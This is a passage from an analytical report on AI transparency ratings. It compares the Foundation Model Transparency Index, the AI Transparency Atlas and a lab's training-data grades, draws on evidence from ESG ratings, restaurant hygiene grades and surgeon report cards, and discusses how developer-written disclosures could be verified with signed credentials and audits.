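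One of the first documents that Blankvoort and colleagues assessed was for Microsoft's Phi-4. Under the question of whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model, the answer was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 33% for transparency, but a check only for whether Microsoft had filled in the box would have given that answer full marks.

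The Lab's scoring also has weaknesses. One person scored the first five summaries and a second checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. This is not comparable with the Index's 89.4%, because someone checking a colleague's answers is much more likely to accept them than to reach the same ones independently.

The grades also depend on how the Lab combines its scores. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores. For Apertus, the Swiss model, that average is 95.2%, which would earn an A+, but they report 92.9% and an A. The Lab's methodology page describes a different calculation, in which assessors add up all the weighted points and divide by the maximum. That would give longer sections more influence and may explain the difference. Both rules are sensible, but readers can't reproduce the grade without knowing which one the Lab used.

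Questions that don't apply drop out of the calculation. Bria AI trains its image models only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. This avoids unfairly penalising a company for not describing web crawling it never did, but it also means that a high grade can reflect either thorough disclosure or simple training data.

### xAI: last in one rating, near the top in another

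In December 2025, the Index placed xAI joint last with 14 points, while the Atlas put it among the leading developers with about 80%. The other companies the Atlas scored at about 80% also did much worse elsewhere.

| Company | Index, 2025 | Atlas, 2025 | AI Accountability Lab, December 2026 (transparency / usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 14 (Grok 3) | About 80% | C / C (Grok 4.5) |
| Anthropic | 46 (Claude 4) | About 80% | C / D+ (Claude Opus 5) |
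| Meta | 31 (Llama 4) | About 80% | C / D+ (Muse Spark) |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | About 80% | C+ / C (MAI Code 1.1 Flash); D / F (Phi-4) |

The difference may come from the choice of questions and their weights. The next table sorts both ratings into four broad subjects and adds the points xAI earned in the Index. The grouping is approximate because the two ratings divide their topics differently.

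| Subject | Share of the Atlas | Share of the Index | xAI's points in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 20% | 34% | 1 of 34 |
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards | 49% | 15% | 2 of 15 |
| Use, effects and oversight after release | None | 22% | 0 of 22 |
| Everything else, such as the model's design and terms of use | 31% | 29% | 11 of 29 |

The Atlas leaves out a subject on which xAI earned nothing in the Index and gives less weight to another on which it earned almost nothing. Applying the Atlas's weights to the Index's results would still raise xAI's score only from 14 to about 19, because the Atlas gives nearly half its weight to safety, on which the Index team also found very little.

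Most of the gap must therefore come from differences within the subjects. For one thing, the ratings assessed different models. The Index examined Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, and gave it no points for disclosing risks or the safeguards built into the model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, all of which count for a lot in the Atlas. Both ratings could be accurate if xAI published much more about safety in the months between.

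The Atlas and the Index also differ in what earns marks. The Atlas gives full marks if language models judge a passage to be specific and substantial. The Index often requires a particular fact, such as which outside organisations tested the model before release. A card with several pages on safety could therefore get full marks from the Atlas but lack many of the facts the Index requires.

The Index and the Atlas both relied on public documents for xAI, so differences in sources explain less of its score than one might expect. They do help to explain its rank, because seven of its competitors wrote their own reports for the Index, sometimes including facts that were not public before. The Atlas gave no company that opportunity.

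Nobody can tell precisely how much each cause contributes to the gap without scoring the same version of Grok by both methods. Until someone does that, a buyer can't take the 80% as evidence that the Index's scoring was too strict, or the 14 as evidence that the Atlas's was too lenient.

The Lab's results also reverse the order at the top of the Index. IBM and Writer have the Index's two highest scores, but in its preliminary analysis the Lab found no training-data summaries for their recent models. These include Palmyra X5, the model for which Writer scored 72 points. Writer gave the Index team detailed answers about that model's data but, as far as the Lab can tell, has not published them in the form that EU law requires. A buyer could still read Writer's published report to the Index, but a rights holder looking for the official summary would not find one.

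### The same problem in ESG ratings

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer. ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and fund managers use them to decide what to buy. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six prominent ESG raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall perfectly in step. Credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

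Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and separated three causes of disagreement. Scope differs when one rater covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Weight differs when raters attach different importance to the same subject. Measurement differs when they assess the same subject in different ways, for instance when one judges a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

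The rough calculation for xAI is consistent with this, since adopting the Atlas's proportions closes only about 5 points of the 66-point gap between the two scores. One company and two ratings are far too few to estimate the shares properly. But if AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, letting readers choose their own weights would not bring the scores much closer together.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect": raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. This could affect the two researchers who score a company for the Index, since they assess all 100 indicators with some idea of its reputation. The Atlas handles each topic in a separate step, which may reduce the effect, though a language model can learn a company's reputation from its training data.

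Credit ratings may agree so well because the agencies are all predicting the same event, whether a borrower will default, and their predictions can later be checked against what happened. Transparency ratings have no such event to predict. The nearest equivalent would be to test whether readers with a real task, like the retailer's auditor, find what they need more often in the documents of highly rated companies than in those of low-rated ones.

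### What would a standard have to fix?

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first work out who needs information and for what decision, and then make their disclosures more consistent and comparable. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in the argument. The order still makes sense, because a standard that chose its questions before identifying its audience could produce scores that agree with each other but don't help anyone make a decision.

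IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A system can reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users, so its rating consists of five levels instead of a single number. Each level has requirements that an assessor can check.

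IEEE 7001 would need a lot of adaptation for the retailer's auditor. It mainly covers why a system acted as it did, and its higher levels for users require the system to explain its own behaviour. That is closer to explainability than to a record of who built a model and from what. A robot could reach the highest level for users while its maker kept the origin of its training data secret.

The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, fits the subject better. It provides a common vocabulary for what organisations might disclose about an AI system and explains which items matter to which audiences. If the Index and the Atlas both used it, readers could at least see which questions in the two ratings concern the same thing. But it sets no scores or pass marks, so two raters could use its vocabulary and still disagree about whether a given disclosure is good enough. In the ESG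 study's terms, it would help with scope but leave most of the measurement problem unsolved.

A common form does not solve that problem either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the template for training-data summaries a "uniform baseline", and every developer must answer the same questions in it. The Lab's grades for the completed forms range from A+ to F. The template makes the summaries easier to compare, since a reader can put two answers to the same question side by side, but a rater still has to decide whether "may use" counts as an answer.

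A rating standard would therefore have to include worked examples of passing and failing answers, as the Index now does for its indicators. It would have to specify whether a score applies to a company, a model or a document, and on what date, because xAI's case shows how much can change in six months. It would also need rules for questions that don't apply and for facts that only a supplier knows. The Index gives a point for naming that supplier, but another rater could reasonably give none. Publishing both kinds of case as a third answer, separate from yes and no, would let readers decide how to count them.

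Evidence is harder to standardise. Raters who use only public documents treat companies equally and let anyone check the result, but they miss what a company would disclose if asked. A rater could publish two scores, one from public documents before contacting the company and one after the company's reply. The Index team already keeps initial and final scores, which is close to this.

Any standard would also have to change as the technology does. The Index team had good reasons to replace its questions in 2025, because the 2023 list predated AI agents and much of the current use of AI-generated training data. Statistical offices face the same problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and many calculate both the old and new versions for a period so that they can link the two series. The Index could do the same by scoring companies on both sets of questions whenever it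 changes them. Doing this for even three or four companies would have shown how much of the fall in 2025 came from harder questions.

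## What does a rating add to the documents it scores?

Even if every assessor calculated ratings the same way, a deployer could ask why it needs a rating when it could read the documents. Barclay and colleagues suggest four uses for a number: comparing models, setting a minimum score for adoption, monitoring confidence in a model over its years of use, and pushing developers to write better documentation. Better documentation would benefit even deployers who never look at a score.

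### Choosing a model

Comparing models by rating saves the most time when there are many candidates. Suppose the retailer finds 200 models that can sort reviews and needs 20 minutes to read the documents for each. Reading them all would take about 67 hours, or a little over three if a rating let the retailer discard all but ten models. But the rating would have to cover all 200. The 2025 Index scored one model from each of 13 companies. The AI Transparency Atlas could score 200 cheaply, but nobody has checked its results against human scoring.

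A minimum score is riskier, because a trivial difference can decide the outcome, so the score works better as a warning than as a pass mark. A minimum of 40 on the 2025 Index would admit Google (41) and exclude Amazon (39). A very low minimum is safer. A minimum of 20 would exclude only Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, and the next company up, Alibaba, scored 26.

Any minimum score also penalises unscored models. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can leave a market worse off overall if it is costly or very imperfect, even though it gives buyers better information. Buyers come to expect less of uncertified products, which can drive out good producers who have no certificate. The Index leaves out universities and non-profit developers, so a buyer who insisted on an Index score would reject Apertus, the Swiss model whose training-data summary earned an A.

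### Keeping an eye on a model

Monitoring is the weakest of the four uses, at least with today's ratings. The Index scored AI21 Labs for Jurassic-2 in 2024 and for a newer model, Jamba 1.6, in 2025. A company still running Jurassic-2 learns nothing about it from the 2025 score.

The 2019 formula could do better, because an assessor can rescore a model, and the rating falls if the records have gone out of date. But the rating might not fall when researchers discredit a dataset, because a biased dataset with truthful records about its origin could keep its score. Barclay and colleagues separately proposed a system to notify users of problems with source data. Such an alert would help the retailer more than a yearly rating, if somebody had listed the model's datasets.

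### What happens when buyers can't see quality?

The hope that ratings will improve documentation is based on an argument about markets where sellers know more than buyers. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

Suppose three developers sell models that look alike. A buyer who knew everything about the models, including whether the developers had the right to use their training data, would value them at 90, 60 and 30. They cost 70, 50 and 20 to produce. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average value, 60. This doesn't cover the cost of the best model, so its developer leaves the market. The average value of the remaining models is 45, so the middle developer leaves too. Only the worst model is still on sale, although buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of the better ones if they could have recognised them.

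Buyers can also judge quality by brands, warranties and their own experience, which Dranove and Jin (2010) discuss in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics. The retailer will soon learn from using a model whether it sorts reviews properly, but not where its training data came from. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers struggle to judge it even after using it, and Dranove and Jin note that demand for outside information is usually stronger for such goods.

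### Why don't good developers simply disclose?

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that they will. Assume that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers can check and understand it. The three developers then disclose one after another, a process that economists call unravelling:

| Who has disclosed so far | Value buyers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing next |
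|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3 = 60 | The best developer, which gains 30 |
| The best | (60 + 30) ÷ 2 = 45 | The middle developer, which gains 15 |
| The best and the middle | 30 | Nobody, since buyers have worked out the last value |

If this always happened, nobody would need a rating or a disclosure law. But Dranove and Jin report that it often doesn't. AI developers are no exception, since many of the most-downloaded models come with no information about their training data.

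One reason is the cost of disclosure, since a list of training sources may attract a copyright lawsuit or help a competitor. Suppose that disclosure costs each developer 20. The best developer still discloses because it gains 30, but the middle one stays silent because it would gain only 15. Buyers continue to value the two silent developers at 45. A rating does little to reduce this cost, and answering 100 questions for the Index adds to it. One company told the Index team in 2025 that it was too busy to prepare a report.

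A rating might still change what buyers assume about developers that don't disclose. If buyers saw a very low score next to every silent developer and valued each of them at 30, the middle developer would gain 30 by disclosing, which is more than the 20 it would pay to do so.

Disclosure also fails when buyers can't interpret it, and this is the failure a common rating is best suited to fix. Suppose disclosure costs only 12, but just one buyer in three understands the documents and the others still assume a value of 60. The best developer now gains 30 from a third of its buyers. That averages 10 across all of them, which is less than the cost, so even the best developer doesn't disclose. If a common rating made the documents understandable to everyone, the best developer would gain 30 again and disclose, and the middle developer would then disclose too, for a gain of 15.

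A transparency rating measures how much a developer has disclosed, not how good its model is. If all three developers disclosed everything, all three would get full marks, and buyers who looked only at the marks would again assume an average value of 60. The rating can help good developers stand out only if some buyers, or their advisers, also read the documents.

Some developers also don't know the answers. Suppose three more developers have models of the same values, 90, 60 and 30, but can't tell how good their own models are because they adapted them from other people's work. They have nothing to disclose, so if the worst of the original developers stays silent too, buyers can't tell it apart from them and will value its model at (30 + 3 × 60) ÷ 4 = 52.5 instead of 30. The Index's rule about naming the company that holds a missing fact helps because it gives an uninformed developer a way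 to show that it isn't hiding anything.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known evidence on simple grades comes from restaurants. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored hygiene for years before a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their results as a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Because the inspections already existed, the change comes close to testing what a grade adds to the records behind it, although it also made the results much easier to find.

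In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied restaurant hygiene grade cards by combining three years of inspections with tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions data. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. With the cards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

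Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurants there received a card after an inspection but could choose whether to display it. The effect on their hygiene scores was only slightly different from the effect where display was mandatory. This fits the unravelling argument, since a standard card makes the information easy to understand. But Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory.

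The result for hospital admissions is now in doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal, and the question is still disputed.

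The dispute also affects how to interpret the higher inspection scores. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more generous. Without that evidence, it is still clear that the grades influenced where people spent their money, but less clear that they made the food safer. An AI rating could also change what people buy, and even lead to higher scores, without making any model easier to audit.

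Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* examines New York, which introduced compulsory hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 2010. Restaurants with an A got higher customer ratings for food, service and even decor, and the letter mattered more than the inspection score behind it. This is only a correlation, and well-run restaurants may do everything better. But if customers treat a hygiene grade as a sign of good decor, buyers could easily treat a transparency score as a sign of a safe model.

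In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied restaurant inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, where displaying a grade was voluntary. Only 58% of inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them, but among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants didn't disclose their grades to show that they didn't need them. A famous AI developer might reason the same way, so its absence from a voluntary rating doesn't necessarily mean it has something to hide.

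### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the adjustment misses. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and ten very ill ones, each with a 20% risk, and the adjustment treats them all alike. The surgeon can lower the expected death rate from 3.8% to 2% by refusing the ten very ill patients, without operating any better.

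David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national Medicare records to compare heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. Surgeons and hospitals did shift surgery towards healthier patients. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to their condition, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

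AI developers can choose easy cases too. For the 2024 Index, each company nominated the model it wanted scored. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, acknowledge that a company could pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one. A buyer should therefore check that the score belongs to the model on offer. Choosing easy cases would probably do less harm here than in surgery, where a refused patient may go without an operation.

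Hygiene grades and surgical report cards try to measure the quality of a service, while a transparency rating measures how much a company discloses about its AI models. Evidence from restaurants and hospitals shows that buyers and sellers respond to simple public scores, but not how much a transparency score would improve AI models.

### Do better documents change which models people use?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked for Hugging Face wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model, taking 40 minutes on average. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models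 whose cards they left unchanged.

In the later batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference. With such small groups, a few models that became popular by chance could have produced much of the 29% rise. The experiment is some evidence that documentation attracts users, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

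More downloads also don't mean better choices. A good model card should lead some people to decide against using a model, and a download count doesn't show whether the model suits the people who download it.

People may value model cards mainly as instructions. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the length of the documentation and the number of code examples were among the best predictors of downloads. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from its documentation, and the predicted number fell when the researchers deleted the section on how to use the dataset. Neither result shows cause and effect, since developers probably put more work into documenting popular models. But if users come for the code examples, a developer could attract them without revealing anything about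 where its data came from, so market demand for documentation would not imply demand for transparency.

Labels may have a more direct effect on trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. A certification label made people more willing to trust and use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. The survey covered imagined uses. It could not show whether the extra trust was deserved, and if a label raises trust in good and bad systems alike, it helps sellers more than buyers.

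None of these studies tested what a rating adds. A direct test would give all buyers the same documents, give half the buyers a rating as well, and ask everyone to choose a model for a task where the best choice is known. If the buyers with the rating chose better, or equally well in less time, the case for a rating would be much stronger.

### Has the Index made companies disclose more?

When the Index began in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which Bommasani and colleagues calculate raised the average score by 14.2 points. This new information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer roughly half of their points. AI21 Labs also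 published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process.

Some of the new information had little substance. The largest share was about the people who create training data, and much of that was companies stating that they hired no outside workers to do it. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting text written by its model.

It is also unclear whether the ranking itself caused the change. If a poor score in 2023 had embarrassed companies into improving, those scored that year should have done better in 2024 than the newcomers, but they averaged only one point more (58.5 against 57.5). The pattern was much clearer in an earlier audit of face recognition. The three companies it named in 2017 greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two it had not named still had large gaps a year later. For the Index, being asked 100 specific questions may have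 mattered more than being ranked. The comparison between returning companies and newcomers is rough, though, because the newcomers could read the questions in advance, and two companies from 2023, Cohere and Inflection, declined to return.

Some developers told the Index team that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. This is the best support for Barclay and colleagues' expectation that users would want such information, although Bommasani and colleagues don't report how many developers gave this reason.

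The pressure was not enough to keep companies involved. The share of invited companies that took part fell by more than half in 2025. All seven participants had taken part before, so the Index persuaded no new companies to write a report that year. According to Wan and colleagues, one company declined because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers.

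That second reason is surprising, because companies that sell mainly to businesses did best. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer averaged 68, while the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. All four wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model.

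Both attitudes make sense if large customers can get their answers privately. Several developers told the Index team that they share much more with customers than they can publish. A bank that spends millions on a model can require answers in its contract. A public rating is more useful to the retailer, which lacks that bargaining power.

A rating can include companies that don't volunteer. Of the six companies that the Index team scored without a report in 2025, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded after seeing their initial scores. A company that refuses to take part then gets a low score instead of no score, which gives it a stronger reason to participate.

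Even so, the effect of ranking seems limited. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to aim for high ones. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025 (Stanford CRFM). Their high rankings in 2023 did not give them enough reason to stay transparent.

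Asking companies questions may have achieved more than ranking them. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. By the end of the 2025 Index, 8 of its 13 companies had disclosed their protections, some for the first time in response to the Index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

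A fixed list of questions also makes omissions visible. A reader of a model card may not notice that it never mentions where the data came from. In the Index's reports, the same sentence about proprietary information appears under 27 of the 100 questions for Anthropic. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 questions and gave specific reasons for some, such as the danger that attackers who knew its data sources could tamper with them. A deployer can challenge or accept a stated reason.

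### One score or several?

A single overall score can hide the one thing a deployer needs to know. The usual reply is that raters can publish a score for each topic and let deployers set their own minimums. The Index does publish such scores. Its topics include the acquisition of training data, which matters most to the retailer's auditor, and risks, which matter more to the hospital choosing a model for medical summaries.

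| Company | Total score | Data acquisition (12 questions) | Risks (5 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 60% |

Suppose the retailer and the hospital each require at least half the points on their own topic. The retailer would consider IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The hospital would reject Writer, which has the second-highest total, and consider Anthropic and OpenAI, which the retailer would reject. A minimum based on the total score could not produce both lists, so the reply largely answers the objection.

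Scores based on fewer questions are less reliable. Writer met two of the five questions on risks and OpenAI met three, so a single judgement is the difference between rejection and acceptance. If the two scorers' initial disagreements were spread evenly and independently, the chance of at least one disagreement in a set of five questions would be 1 − 0.894⁵, or about 43%. The scorers later settled their disagreements, but a hospital still shouldn't reject a model over one question without reading the answer.

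Topic scores can also hide the crucial fact, though on a smaller scale. The data acquisition score covers public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, the pay of data workers and several other subjects. A company could get more than half marks while refusing to name its licensed sources, even though those names might be all the auditor wants to know. Splitting the score further would solve this, but would eventually produce 100 separate marks, one for each answer.

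At that point the deployer is reading documents again, though in a much more convenient form. It can compare every company's answer to the same question, and the marks show which answers are missing or too vague. If the deployer has a short list of models and a few essential questions, these answers are probably more useful than any score calculated from them. The total score is most useful earlier, when there are too many models to read about each one.

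## Can a rating be trusted when developers write the documents?

In its report for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing the data. The estimate is useful to anyone trying to work out what AI models cost. IBM earned the point for it even though its accuracy is hard to check, since Wan and colleagues note that outsiders find such costs very difficult to estimate.

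There is no particular reason to doubt IBM's figure, but today's ratings mostly measure whether a statement exists and whether it is useful, rather than whether it is true. The 2019 formula includes accuracy, but Barclay and colleagues let an assessor give 3 out of 4 to anything believable, even without evidence that others can check.

A convincing lie therefore gets the same score as an honest claim without proof. The well-documented model in the 2019 paper is rated 3.46. If its supplier had lied about who labelled the data, the rating would stay the same until somebody found out. The labeller's accuracy score would then fall from 3 to 1 and the model's rating to 3.19, still well above the 2.90 of the ageing in-house model, whose records are honest but out of date.

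### How can a score rise without anyone learning more?

In 2024, AI21 Labs told the Index team that training its model had caused between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. The top of that range is 150 times the bottom, so readers learn little from it, but Wan and colleagues still treat it as a disclosure that the company later withdrew.

Meta's emissions figures for Llama 4 are precise but can mislead. The model card lists training emissions as 1,999 tonnes by one method and zero by another, which accounts for Meta's purchases of renewable energy. Both figures may be correct, but a company that published only the zero would leave most readers with the wrong impression.

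Developers can also learn to tailor their answers to the scorers. In 2025 the Index team gave companies a sample answer to each question for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM follows the sample's format. A shared format probably helps readers compare answers, but the samples also show a less willing company how little it needs to write. After seeing their first scores, companies changed or clarified their answers to about 19 questions each. Some of those changes will have added facts and others will have only improved the wording, but the total score doesn't distinguish between them.

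Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers could aim for a high score in the AI Transparency Atlas by concentrating on the most heavily weighted topics. Detailed passages on jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and child safety would earn 16 points, more than the 13 available for describing the training data and how the developer processed it. Mamirov and colleagues reply that vague statements score less than substantial ones, that three language models judge each passage, and that selective disclosure will become obvious when people compare developers or follow one over time.

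These safeguards should reduce what developers gain from empty text. They would not catch an invented test result, which might well look more specific than an admission that nobody had run the test.

### What has gone wrong in published documents?

Some published information is wrong. Books3, a collection of pirated books, carried a permissive licence, but that licence gave developers no valid permission to use the books. Other information may be correct but describe a different model from the one rated. The risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's 2025 report are for Granite 3.0, while the Index rated Granite 3.3. IBM may have tested Granite 3.3 too, but a buyer of that model should ask whether it did.

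A developer can also describe its data truthfully without knowing what is in it. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) discusses LAION-5B, a vast public collection of images on which Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the collection was found to contain more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. Any developer could have earned credit for naming LAION-5B as a source without knowing about this material. Naming the source was still valuable, because investigators had trouble working out which other models were trained on the same images.

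Late or missing documents are more common. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index both tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

Even when results appear on time, outsiders can rarely check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. None adequately reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model may do well on a question because the answer was in its training data, so an accurately reported score can still overstate the model's ability.

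Worth and colleagues looked at what the public could find out about systems that had already caused concern. They took 135 incidents mentioning data from a public database, dated between January 2022 and March 2024, and narrowed them down to 54 separate systems. They could not identify the underlying model for 29 of these, including several self-driving and face recognition systems, so they could not look up its training data. The other 25 met an average of two of the Index's ten original questions about data, and nine of them met none.

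Worth and colleagues searched the web without contacting the companies, and systems involved in incidents may not be typical. But an incident is when an auditor is likely to start asking questions.

Most of these cases involve gaps, mix-ups or ignorance, and none shows that a developer lied to get a better rating. Checks on documentation therefore have to catch honest mistakes as well as fraud.

### Following one credential

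In 2019 Barclay and colleagues suggested that digital identity technology could provide the evidence for top scores, and in 2021 they built a demonstration. It uses verifiable credentials, the signed statements mentioned earlier. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the person who curated a model's training data really has a degree in statistics. The check would work like this:

1. The university is the issuer. It has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it puts on its website. It writes a statement that the curator has the degree and signs it with the private key.
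2. The curator is the holder, and keeps the signed statement in a digital wallet.
3. The developer names the curator in the model's bill of materials and gives the address of a program that answers requests on the curator's behalf.
4. The auditor is the verifier, and asks that program for proof. The auditor's software uses the public key to confirm that the university signed the statement and that nobody has altered it. It also checks a register of credentials that issuers have withdrawn.

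If the university later discovers that the curator cheated, it can revoke the credential, and the next check will fail. The publisher of a dataset can do the same if the data turns out to be badly biased. Users of any model that lists the dataset can then see that something is wrong, even if the model's developer stopped updating its records years ago. A model card can't alert them in this way. However, the method only works if the publisher revokes the credential and somebody checks it.

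With selective disclosure, the curator can use the wallet to confirm the degree without giving a date of birth, and can show more to a customer than to the public. Even so, Barclay and colleagues call the inclusion of human contributors controversial and say it needs very careful research.

The credential proves that the university made the statement, which is useful because the university isn't selling the model. But the auditor has to know which issuers to trust, because a fictitious university can produce signatures as mathematically sound as a real one's. Barclay and colleagues created a fictitious university to try out their software, registering a web address for it and setting it up to issue credentials.

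A valid signature can also be attached to a claim with little detail. One sample credential in the 2021 paper contains only a code that identifies the dataset and the entry "Data Ethically Sourced: YES". The signature shows who made the claim, but not what they meant by "ethically". A curator's degree also doesn't show that they did the work well. Barclay and colleagues cite MIT research that found many labelling errors in widely used datasets.

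Keeping the system running could be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The program that answers queries about a model has to stay online at a known address for as long as anyone might ask about the model, which for the retailer's model means at least six years. Even ordinary web links break, as Barclay and colleagues found with GoogleNet. Their 2021 demonstration used simulated information about contributors, and they had not yet tested it with practitioners or shown that it could run at scale.

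Under the 2019 formula, this effort adds little to the rating. In the well-documented model, proof of the curator's qualification would raise the accuracy score from 3 to 4 and the curator's overall score from 3.46 to 3.72.

### What does a signature on a bill of materials prove?

A cheaper option is to sign the bill of materials itself. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing the components of software, and programmers' tools can fill in the lists automatically. In 2021 Barclay and colleagues found that the existing formats did not suit AI models well, so they wrote a simple one with entries for datasets and people. SPDX and CycloneDX have both since added fields for models and datasets.

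To sign a list, the developer's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the list. The software then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that it is unchanged. The list can also include a hash of each dataset, so an auditor with a copy of the data can check that it is the same version.

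If a developer trained its model on pirated books and left them off its list of training data, the signature on the document would still pass every check. Automatic tools can reduce accidental omissions by recording which files a training program loads. But they can't detect whether the authors gave permission or whether the labellers had proper training, so a person has to supply that information.

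The signature does make a false list riskier for the developer, because the developer can't easily deny having made the statement or quietly replace it later. This could matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

### Letting outsiders in

Someone with access to the developer's records can compare the published list with what the developer actually used. Few developers report giving outsiders that access. The 2025 Index includes a question on whether any third party has direct access to a model's training data, and at least 11 of the 13 companies earned no point for it.

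Outside evaluators more often test how a model behaves, as METR and Apollo Research have done for OpenAI. These tests can uncover risks that the developer missed, but they don't show whether its list of data sources is complete.

An audit of the records could test whether a statement is true, which no rating based on public documents can do, but it would take experts a lot of time. The terms of publication also matter, because a company might want to remove details such as the names of data suppliers from the report as confidential. If the company grants access voluntarily, an auditor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to criticise it.

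Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency makes possible. An auditor could help by publishing even a short finding, for example that the developer's list of data sources matched its internal records. A rating could give extra credit for that finding, and readers would know that the auditor had checked the list, even if they couldn't see every source on it. Only five of the 13 companies in the Index currently name the outside organisations they pay to assess risks.

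### What can a deployer test?

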